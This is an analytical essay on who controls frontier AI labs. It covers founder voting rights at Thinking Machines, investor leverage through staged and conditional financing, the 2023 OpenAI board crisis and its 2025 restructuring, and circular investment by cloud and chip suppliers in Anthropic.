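Thinking Machines Lab, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has the most extreme terms reported at an AI lab. In spring 2025 it was close to raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Information reported that documents shown to potential investors gave Murati as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other directors four. According to a follow-up article in The Information, this would give her an effective veto over accepting an acquisition offer, firing executives and approving their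 pay. Lawyers in that article called this level of control unprecedented.

The founding team would also hold shares with 100 times the normal votes, according to *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025). With that multiple, just over 1% of the equity is enough for a majority of the shareholder vote. Insiders had earlier held shares with 100 votes each at Theranos, according to Lee's *Inside Private Tech Voting Structures*. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company, was later convicted of defrauding investors.

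Murati's board vote protects her from dismissal by the other directors, which extra shareholder votes might not. A founder with a majority of the shareholder vote can replace hostile directors, but those directors may dismiss the founder first. In 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. At her own company, Murati has more votes than the rest of the board, so she could defeat a motion to dismiss her. She would still owe a director's duties when casting that vote, so a shareholder could challenge it in court more easily than a veto attached to common stock.

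The evidence for these terms is good but incomplete. Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines* also describes board votes that outweigh all the others combined. However, Thinking Machines declined to comment to Garfinkle, and later investors may have negotiated changes.

Investors disagreed about whether such terms made sense. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that they defeat the purpose of a board, since the other directors no longer have a real say in decisions such as when to sell. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures thought there were reasons to accept them. In his view, a large technology company would probably pay one or two billion dollars to get Murati's team, so the liquidation preference would return the investors' money if the company did badly, and they would own part of the next Google if it did well. But the preference protects investors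 only if the buyer's money goes to the company. If a buyer simply hired the team away, the company might have little left to pay them.

### Large investments without a board seat

Other investors in frontier labs have put in very large sums without asking for control. A July 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished in The Currency as *The investors with a new way to win in Silicon Valley*, describes a new generation of investors who are changing venture capital as companies stay private longer. Its main example is Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, then the only outside investor on Anthropic's board. Spark led Anthropic's third round in May 2023.

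That round raised $450 million, when the median third round was about $25 million, according to figures in Weiss. Later rounds were far larger, but leading one didn't bring the same access. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, says it co-led one of them with Capital Group, Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, ICONIQ and XN. None of the six had a representative on the board in July 2026.

Investors in a large round get little control partly because their stakes are small. A fund that puts $1 billion into a lab worth $500 billion owns 0.2% of it, and a board cannot give a seat to every holder of 0.2%. Weinberg writes in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* that Amodei's leadership style "frustrates some investors", but a fund with a stake that small can do little except decline to invest again.

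Investors also could not easily sell in protest while Anthropic was private, because they needed the board's approval. Anthropic (2026) warned in February that any transfer of its shares without this approval was void, and that it did not allow special-purpose vehicles (companies set up to hold a single asset) to buy them.

These investors have had little reason to regret the bargain. At least four venture firms stood to make at least ten times their money when Anthropic listed, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. Such returns make it harder for a fund to argue in the next negotiation that it needs a veto to protect its investment.

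### Why founders have the upper hand, and how they could lose it

Founders can insist on such terms because investors have a great deal of money to put into very few companies. American venture investment reached $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly 30% more than in all of 2025, and AI companies took 86% of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026). Private capital funds worldwide also held $4.63 trillion in uninvested money in mid-2025, according to PitchBook data cited by Goodwin. Many of these funds face deadlines for investing it. If a fund rejects a founder's terms, a competitor may accept them within days.

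Maginative reports that several funds declined to invest in Thinking Machines because Murati's pitch gave no information about products or financial plans. The round went ahead without them, which shows that one fund's refusal matters little when others are willing to invest.

A failed round would change this quickly. Weiss explains that when a startup's existing investors decline to invest more, outsiders take it as a warning, since those investors know the company best. A founder's veto over new financing is then worth little, because using it could leave the company without cash. New investors can refuse to rescue the company unless the founder gives up their special rights. Even mediocre results may be enough, and Garfinkle expects later investors to bring back conventional terms if a company disappoints.

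Falling valuations would also weaken founders. If the value of the lab in the example dropped from $5 billion to $1 billion, the late fund's preference would equal the lab's entire value, and a sale would pay the founders and staff nothing. Competitors can more easily hire staff whose shares are worthless, so the founders would badly need new money to keep them. New investors would probably want a preference that ranks ahead of everyone else's.

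According to ION Analytics, venture firms are choosing to lead large late rounds in their best companies themselves, partly to preserve board control. This suggests that they still value control. But they are protecting seats they obtained earlier, which doesn't help a new investor get one.

Founders' rights are part of a company's charter, so they remain in a downturn unless an investor negotiates their removal. A founder who has left can still hold some of them. Removal is much easier to negotiate at a private lab short of cash than at Anthropic or SpaceX, where the founders keep their votes however far the share price falls.

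### Weiss's case against relying on formal control

The same pressures could affect labs whose boards are accountable to a mission. Weiss criticizes structures like Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit for not accounting for informal control and for relying on the assumption that people without a financial interest will make better decisions.

Venture investors exert informal control mainly through staged financing. They provide money in instalments, so a startup that is running out must satisfy them to get more. A fund with no votes could still demand an early release as a condition of the next round. Weiss shows that even a fully public-spirited board might agree to this.

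Suppose a lab's first product would have a net value to society of *V*. A safety feature would raise that value by 10 but reduce profits, and the investor threatens to cut off funding unless the lab releases the product immediately without the feature. If the lab shuts down, the value is zero.

| *V* without the feature | With the feature | Board's choice if free | Board's choice under threat | Loss to society |
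|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with feature (5) | Shut down (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with feature (15) | Release without feature (5) | 10 |

In the last case, the board gives in because a less safe product is still better for society than no product. The board isn't corrupt or insincere, and replacing its members with more devoted people would make no difference unless they were willing to give up a useful product for safety.

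The example works only if the investor's threat is credible. Shutting down the lab would normally cost the investor most of its money, and investors might never make such demands of a board known for refusing them. Liquidation preferences make the threat more credible because an investor with first claim on the proceeds from the lab's assets loses less by closing it. Smaller, more frequent rounds also make it more credible because the lab has to ask its investors for more money sooner. Goodwin describes how some founders now agree to two rounds in a single closing, which weakens the threat by removing one of the points at which investors could refuse to continue.

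Anthropic's founders reduced the pressure by taking money from people who shared their concerns. Its first round, led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, raised $124 million when the median was $11 million. The second, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, raised $580 million. Weiss notes that both men were known for their interest in catastrophic risk. But Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within months of the second round, and a lab can't control what happens to a sympathetic investor's shares after a bankruptcy.

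By late 2026, no venture fund could plausibly have threatened Anthropic with closure. It had $131 billion on hand before the IPO and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the IPO and the private share sale alongside it raised about $117 billion more after costs. The cash on hand and the new money total more than three times the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year from the end of September.

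Staged financing therefore explains much more about a young lab than about Anthropic today. Weiss proposes asking which stakeholder the company can least do without. At Anthropic, the founders, the staff and the suppliers of computing power are better candidates than the investors. Investors can also have leverage over a much larger lab, as they did at OpenAI, where part of the funding depended on the company changing its structure.

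The second weakness concerns competence. Weiss distinguishes between harm managers cause because their interests differ from society's and harm they cause through honest mistakes. Directors with no shares should cause less of the first kind, but they may cause more of the second. They know less about the technology than the people building it, so they may miss a danger or block something safe and useful.

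Lack of expertise is a serious objection to the part-time directors on Anthropic's board, but it applies equally to directors from venture funds. Standard information rights give investors accounts and budgets, and a fund's partner is no more likely than a trustee to understand an evaluation of a model's ability to build weapons. If expertise were the only test, the founders would be a better choice than either. But lack of expertise is easier to remedy than a financial interest, because a board can hire independent evaluators, while taking advice does not reduce a founder's stake of billions of dollars in shares.

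Weiss also warns that unusual structures may put investors off. Between 2013 and 2019, investors made only 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall. The low number could reflect reluctant investors or founders who never considered the form. The structure did not stop Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, from raising $141 billion, though Weiss acknowledges that elite startups can withstand disadvantages that an average one can't.

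### How little outsiders can see

Evidence on much of this is limited because private labs rarely publish their agreements with investors. Anyone can obtain a Delaware company's charter from the state, but it contains only some of the relevant information. While Anthropic was private, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* showed that changing the trust's powers also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board, but it did not show who held which shares.

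Anthropic disclosed far more in its IPO filing in October 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the filing's 33 exhibits, which include the investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and the trust agreement that critics had asked to see. The exhibits also show that two charities had irrevocably given Dario Amodei the votes on their shares. Anthropic still redacted large parts of its commercial agreements, including the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding.

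Other labs have disclosed less. OpenAI's draft IPO filing is confidential. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, says its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure. From that statement, Weiss can only guess that the company's governance or share structure might be unusual.

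## How investors and staff put pressure on OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI has also kept most of its agreements with investors private, but a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, put many of its emails, text messages and depositions on the public record. They document how OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full legal control of the lab, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within five days. Two years later OpenAI changed its corporate structure, and a large investment depended on the change.

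### The lawsuit behind the evidence

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable purpose. His competing lab, xAI, led a consortium that made a formal offer for the nonprofit in February 2025, according to DW.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, an advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, The Free Press Journal reported. Fortune (2026) noted that the judge suggested he would struggle because when the time limit expired is a question of fact. Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

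The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The exhibits are still useful, although Musk's side chose many of them to support its case. Some witnesses also had large financial stakes in OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, estimated his at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

### What the board controlled in 2023

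OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the subsidiary's investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment. The charity's board still oversaw everything, and because a charity has no shareholders, no investor could vote a director out. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose, and that usually only a director or the state attorney general could sue to enforce those duties.

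Microsoft, the largest investor, had a veto over some decisions. GeekWire found in court filings that mergers, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85% of it in 2019. The veto apparently didn't cover the choice of chief executive, since the board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft.

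Microsoft could also influence OpenAI without a vote, by deciding whether to invest again. In 2022 Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, needed OpenAI to reach that figure to justify investing up to $10 billion more. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation. This was the informal control through staged financing that Weiss describes.

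The board knew little about some important products. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from social media. Altman said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the board about the release. Less than two months after the release, Nadella texted Altman to ask when paid subscriptions would start.

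### Five days in November

Sutskever, who was also a director, had spent a year gathering evidence against Altman and produced a 52-page document, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He confirmed at the trial that he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Toner testified the board acted on a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and resistance to oversight, not on a single incident.

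On Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that they were about to dismiss Altman and make her interim chief executive. On Friday she warned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The board announced the dismissal at noon in California, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he left the company hours later. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

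By Saturday, the dismissal had also put a sale of employees' shares in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). Thrive Capital, a venture firm, had been about to lead the purchase at a valuation of $86 billion, almost three times the $29 billion at which it had invested earlier that year. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put the sale's size at up to $1 billion, and possibly more. Spread evenly across OpenAI's 770 employees, $1 billion would have been about $1.3 million each.

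Microsoft spent Saturday preparing a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. It calculated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion to cover their pay and unvested shares, or more than $30 million per employee.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

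By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In the letter, they said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, the South China Morning Post reported. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he changed sides to try to stop the company from being destroyed. The other three directors still refused to give in.

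On Tuesday Altman negotiated his return, texting Microsoft's executives about who should sit on a new board. That night OpenAI announced that he would be chief executive again, though he did not immediately regain his board seat. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, stayed as a director, joined by the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Taylor was to handle an investigation into the dismissal. Plans for the share sale resumed.

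### Who forced the reversal

The staff had the most direct power over the board. When 97% of employees threatened to leave, the directors risked controlling a company that could no longer build or run its models. Scott's account suggests that Microsoft did not start the revolt, because many employees had decided to resign before it publicly offered anyone a job.

The employees' reasons for revolting are less clear. The share sale gave them a financial reason to want Altman back, but in their letter they accused the directors of lacking competence, judgement and care for the mission. Sutskever's motives are also uncertain. He had argued for the dismissal more strongly than almost anyone, and he said he changed his mind to save the company, but he also owned part of it.

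Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave more credible by giving them somewhere to go together, which also changed the choice facing the directors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023) reported that, according to the staff letter, the board had said allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A director could reasonably believe that if no lab would take OpenAI's place. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would probably build similar systems at a company with no nonprofit in charge. By holding out, the board could have lost its influence over the technology without slowing its development.

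Nadella said he wanted to keep the team from going to competitors, including Google and Musk's xAI. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying, "We wanted to hang on to the band." Microsoft also needed OpenAI. Nadella testified that it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and taken on "a massive dependency", GeekWire reported. Cutting off OpenAI's computing would therefore have hurt Microsoft too, while the job offers gave it leverage and protected its investment.

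The evidence of pressure from Thrive is much weaker. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, asked how he could help and did not demand an explanation. This account deserves some caution because its source, *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital* (Beltran, 2023), draws on a flattering profile of Kushner. But Thrive had no need to threaten anyone, because employees could see for themselves that the dismissal endangered the sale.

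Texts about the new board show the extent and limits of Microsoft's influence. According to GeekWire's description of an unredacted version, Scott strongly opposed Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to competitors, and neither joined. Summers joined even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "too risky". Microsoft's executives suggested more than ten people, none of whom was on the initial three-member board, but one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined in March 2024.

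Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but Altman was trying to save the company when he asked Microsoft whether it could "live with" the proposed directors. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety had been the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

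The board weakened its own position by giving Murati less than a day to prepare, surprising its largest investor and offering employees almost no explanation. Shear, whom the board had chosen, said publicly that the process had been handled "very badly" and promised an independent investigation. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement.

Staff might have split if the directors had explained more fully why they fired Altman, especially if Sutskever had presented his evidence and stood by it. The directors may have feared that warning anyone would give Altman time to organise against them, but secrecy did not prevent that. After firing him, they needed employees to trust their judgement but had given them little reason to.

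The most convincing explanation combines all three causes. Employees had enough power to defeat the board, Microsoft gave them a credible alternative, and almost nobody was willing to defend the board because it stayed silent. The directors won some concessions, including the investigation, D'Angelo's continued presence and Altman's temporary absence from the board. But their decision to remove Altman as CEO was reversed, even though it was the decision they had the clearest legal right to make.

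### The amoral drift argument

The Harvard Law Review chapter treats these events as a sign of a wider weakness in labs governed by a mission. It borrows the term "amoral drift" from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how listed companies tend to abandon social commitments over time.

In Hart and Zingales's model, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. A small shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean, but one person's decision is unlikely to affect the outcome, so the shareholder feels little responsibility for it and accepts the higher price. Directors who want to remain in charge therefore adopt the polluting strategy themselves. Many directors also believe, wrongly according to Hart and Zingales, that the law requires them to maximise shareholders' returns.

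The usual remedies take power away from shareholders, through unequal voting rights or a board run by a foundation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Their employees and cloud suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", own equity and so want profits as shareholders do, but they also provide labour or computing power that the labs can't easily replace. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a board's decision may only be able to sell, while the engineers can threaten to stop the company from working.

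This argument explains why voting rules helped OpenAI's directors so little, but it is less convincing about motives. The chapter describes its account of the board's miscalculation as speculative, and employees with no shares might still have revolted over an unexplained dismissal. Shear said that Altman's removal did not result from any specific disagreement on safety, so staff did not have to choose between a clear safety decision and their own wealth. The episode shows that staff can overrule a board, but not that they would do so to release a dangerous model.

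The chapter also overstates how much the employees' equity gained when OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion. It puts the gain at nearly 300%, but the valuation rose by about 176%, which is still enough to affect how people think about their employer.

In an abstract published by LexBlog, Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter object to letting self-appointed guardians decide how much of investors' profit to sacrifice for a mission. They say that only one earlier company, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership, used such guardians, and that the guardians harmed both the investors and the mission. One company is a small sample, but OpenAI's directors did show that people with a public-spirited purpose can handle power badly.

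### How a funding condition changes a charter

The 2023 crisis was sudden, but investors can also influence a lab's structure slowly by making part of their investment conditional. They pay this part, called a conditional tranche, or keep it as equity, only if the company meets a stated condition.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced it would replace its capped-profit structure. According to GeekWire, a financing led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank was contingent on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. SoftBank could therefore influence the corporate structure without needing a vote on it.

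Suppose a lab has $10 billion in cash and must pay $25 billion for computing power over the next year. An investor with no votes agrees to provide $20 billion, but will pay half of it only if the lab changes its charter by 31 December.

| Board's decision | Cash at the start | Investor's money | Computing bill | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the charter | $10 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |
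| Keep the charter | $10 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion | −$5 billion |

The directors can keep the existing charter, but they must then find another $5 billion or break a contract. Directors who would have rejected the new charter on its merits may therefore vote for it. The investor's influence comes from the size of the shortfall and the difficulty of filling it.

The condition can also apply to money the lab has already received. Suppose the investor pays all $20 billion at once, but half of it turns from equity into a loan, repayable immediately, if the deadline passes. If the lab keeps its charter, it is again $5 billion short, but now the investor is a creditor who can demand money the lab may have already spent.

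Like the funding threats Weiss describes, such a condition works only if the lab believes the investor will enforce it. A lab that has signed large contracts expecting the funding is less able to test whether the investor will do so, or to look for another investor.

The deadline also strengthened Microsoft's position at OpenAI. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" there but could veto the restructuring. SoftBank's financing depended on the restructuring, which required Microsoft's consent. In the example above, a third party with such a veto could ask for almost anything that cost the lab less than losing the conditional $10 billion.

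Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed widely about OpenAI's value. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated it at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated it at $353 billion. The two companies signed a preliminary agreement on 11 September 2025 and completed the deal on 28 October, about two months before SoftBank's deadline.

### What changed in October 2025

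The deal, a recapitalisation that replaced the old ownership interests with new ones, turned OpenAI's for-profit business into a public benefit corporation valued at $500 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%. Microsoft's preliminary agreement had given it 32.5%, before the SoftBank round diluted its stake.

| | Before | After |
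|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Its board oversaw the whole organisation | It appoints the company's directors through a Class N share |
| Investors' profits | Capped at up to 100 times their investment | No cap |
| Who can declare artificial general intelligence (AGI) | OpenAI's board | An independent panel |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology | A declaration of AGI would end its access to future models | Rights run through 2032, regardless of any declaration |

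Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The change to the AGI clause reduced the board's power over Microsoft. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Under the earlier terms, the board could have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The board might never have done so, given how much OpenAI relied on Microsoft, but the possibility gave the board some bargaining power.

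The nonprofit's financial bargain is harder to judge. It lost its claim on profits above the caps, but those caps were extremely high. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was very constraining. A cap of 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would be $1.3 trillion, and Microsoft's 27% stake would reach that value only if OpenAI were worth about $4.8 trillion. The nonprofit traded a claim that might have paid nothing for a stake that was valuable immediately, but the old claim could have been worth far more if OpenAI became one of the richest companies in history.

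At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, for a total of about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Share sales since the recapitalisation have probably diluted the Foundation and Microsoft. For example, if new investors received 10% of the enlarged company and neither owner bought more, the Foundation's 26% would fall to 23.4% and Microsoft's 27% to 24.3%. The Foundation's rights to additional shares could offset some of its dilution. OpenAI's IPO filing should show the exact percentages when it is published.

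### The Class N share and its critics

The Foundation's control comes from the Class N share, so it could sell all its ordinary shares without weakening that control. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar, that the Class N share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. The Foundation also has sole authority over "safety and security decisions".

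Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. They object that OpenAI's articles of incorporation don't define safety and security decisions. Delaying a model's release, limiting its use or refusing to train it could each count as a safety decision, and each could cost shareholders money. The Foundation could intervene in much of the business under a broad reading, but perhaps only in rare emergencies under a narrow one.

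The coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, to pause the IPO or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses these risks. In its letter, the coalition describes the nonprofit's power as a danger to investors, because the Foundation must put its mission ahead of the share price. This is a sensible argument to make to the SEC, whose job is to protect investors, but the coalition is more concerned about whether the Foundation will really act as a charity.

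State attorneys general supervise charities. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepted OpenAI's restructuring on conditions set out in a memorandum dated 27 October 2025. According to the coalition, those conditions bind OpenAI to keep the Foundation operating as a genuine nonprofit under California's charitable trust law. Bonta's office has since confirmed to the coalition that it is investigating OpenAI. The investigation shows that someone outside the company can still challenge its conduct, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the conditions.

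OpenAI argues that the nonprofit kept control and gained far more money for its mission. Altman told the court that OpenAI had created one of the world's largest nonprofits, with a role in protecting the technology (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). Sutskever testified that the mission was larger than the structure. He likened the difference funding makes to an AI lab to the difference between an ant and a cat.

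The claim about resources is true on paper, but the Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.025% of the year-end value of its holdings. It had held its new stake for only two months by then, so its grants from 2026 onward will be a fairer test.

A more serious weakness in the claim about control is that the two boards have mostly the same members. In May 2026 the Foundation's board had eight members, including Altman, and all of them except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee, made up the company's board. Directors can behave differently when they act for the Foundation, because they must put the mission first, but they would be overruling a company they also run. The overlap does at least make it harder for managers to keep the Foundation uninformed.

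The Foundation's board could legally dismiss Altman again, but it would still need most of the staff to stay. Another company would find it much harder to hire them all than in 2023. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate for hiring them was about 29% of OpenAI's 2023 valuation of $86 billion. The same share of its 2026 valuation of $852 billion would be nearly $250 billion. Employees could still resign separately, though, and those with valuable shares may not need another job immediately.

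## Cloud and chip companies as investors and suppliers

Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and also sells it computing power. Amazon and Google are likewise both investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it, and chip companies have now joined them. Alongside Anthropic's IPO, seven suppliers committed $26 billion to its non-voting shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). They were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory-chip maker Micron, and TSMC Partners, a subsidiary of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Much of the money that suppliers invest in a lab comes back to them as sales.

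### How the money goes round

This loop is often called circular financing. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for 10% of a lab, and the lab agrees to spend $8 billion on the company's services over four years. Providing those services costs the cloud company 60 cents for every dollar it charges.

| Event | Cloud company's accounts | Lab's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Cash falls by $10 billion; it gains an asset, shares worth $10 billion | Cash and shareholders' equity each rise by $10 billion |
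| Spending commitment | $8 billion of future orders, not yet revenue | $8 billion obligation, disclosed in the notes but not yet a debt |
| Each year of use | $2 billion of revenue, $1.2 billion of costs | $2 billion expense |
| New investors value the lab at twice as much | A gain of $10 billion on the shares | No effect on profit |

Over four years, the cloud company pays $10 billion for the shares, spends $4.8 billion providing the services, and receives $8 billion for those services. Its 10% stake therefore costs it a net $6.8 billion. The lab receives $8 billion of computing and $2 billion in cash to spend as it likes.

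The revenue is real, because the lab uses the computers. But the lab is paying with its supplier's money, so these sales are poor evidence that anyone wants the lab's products. The cloud company can report rising sales and a rise in the value of its stake, though both depend on the same customer. If the lab failed after two years, the cloud company would write off its shares, lose $4 billion of expected orders and be $8.4 billion out of pocket.

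A cloud company would still have its computers if its AI partner ran out of money. In internal documents obtained by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, one cloud company noted that it could then resell the capacity or use it itself, according to the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

The same report lists the sums that were public at the time. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment attached to Amazon's latest $4 billion investment. Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. In a later deal, Microsoft and Nvidia together pledged to invest up to $15 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to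 AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Some contracts combine the sale and the investment. AMD's July agreement to supply Anthropic with hardware also commits AMD to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. AMD met part of that commitment by buying $2.5 billion of shares at the IPO, according to the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*.

Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent for Broadcom's own equipment. Rijo describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

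Amazon's convertible notes from Anthropic have a face value of $6.2 billion and convert into 1.84 billion shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. At the IPO price, those shares were worth $152.8 billion. Anthropic records the notes as a liability at their current value, so it reports a loss when its shares become more valuable. Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion loss in the filing to this effect. Before the IPO, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion, which was $15.7 billion more than Anthropic's valuation of $130.5 billion.

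### Who owns how much

Anthropic's final prospectus gives its largest shareholders' exact stakes. OpenAI has published nothing comparable since its 2025 restructuring, so the best available figures are March estimates by the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*. These estimates assume that Microsoft bought few or no shares in the latest round.

| Investor | OpenAI (estimate, March 2026) | Anthropic (after its IPO) |
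|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23% | At least 0.09% |
| Amazon | 1.8%, or about 6% if it pays all it has pledged | 14.6%, or 23.6% if all its notes convert |
| Google | None listed | 13.4% |
| Nvidia | About 4% | At least 0.9% |

The Anthropic figures for Microsoft and Nvidia cover only what they bought alongside the IPO, not any earlier purchases. In March, Siegler estimated Nvidia's stake at 2.6%, based on its pledge to invest $10 billion. Cape Fear Advisors infers that Nvidia fulfilled that pledge only at the IPO, when the same money bought far less of the company.

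A 12% ownership cap, which Amazon has chosen not to waive, limits how quickly it can convert its Anthropic notes into shares. Amazon's 14.6% stake is above 12% of the shares outstanding, so the cap presumably uses a wider count that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. The remaining notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted by the time they fall due.

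Siegler calculates that four companies, including SoftBank with 13%, own almost half of OpenAI. Without Amazon's conditional investment, the total is about 42%. Neither figure measures control, because OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which generally have no voting rights.

### Dependence without votes

A supplier's stake in Anthropic is a poor guide to how much Anthropic has promised to pay that supplier. In the table, the minimum payments to Google and Amazon come from Lichtenberg's reporting, and the other figures come from two Cape Fear Advisors posts.

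| Supplier | Stake in Anthropic | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | At least 0.09% | About $125.2 billion in rent over five years |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least 0.09% | At least $47.2 billion by June 2033 |
| SpaceX | None reported | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 |

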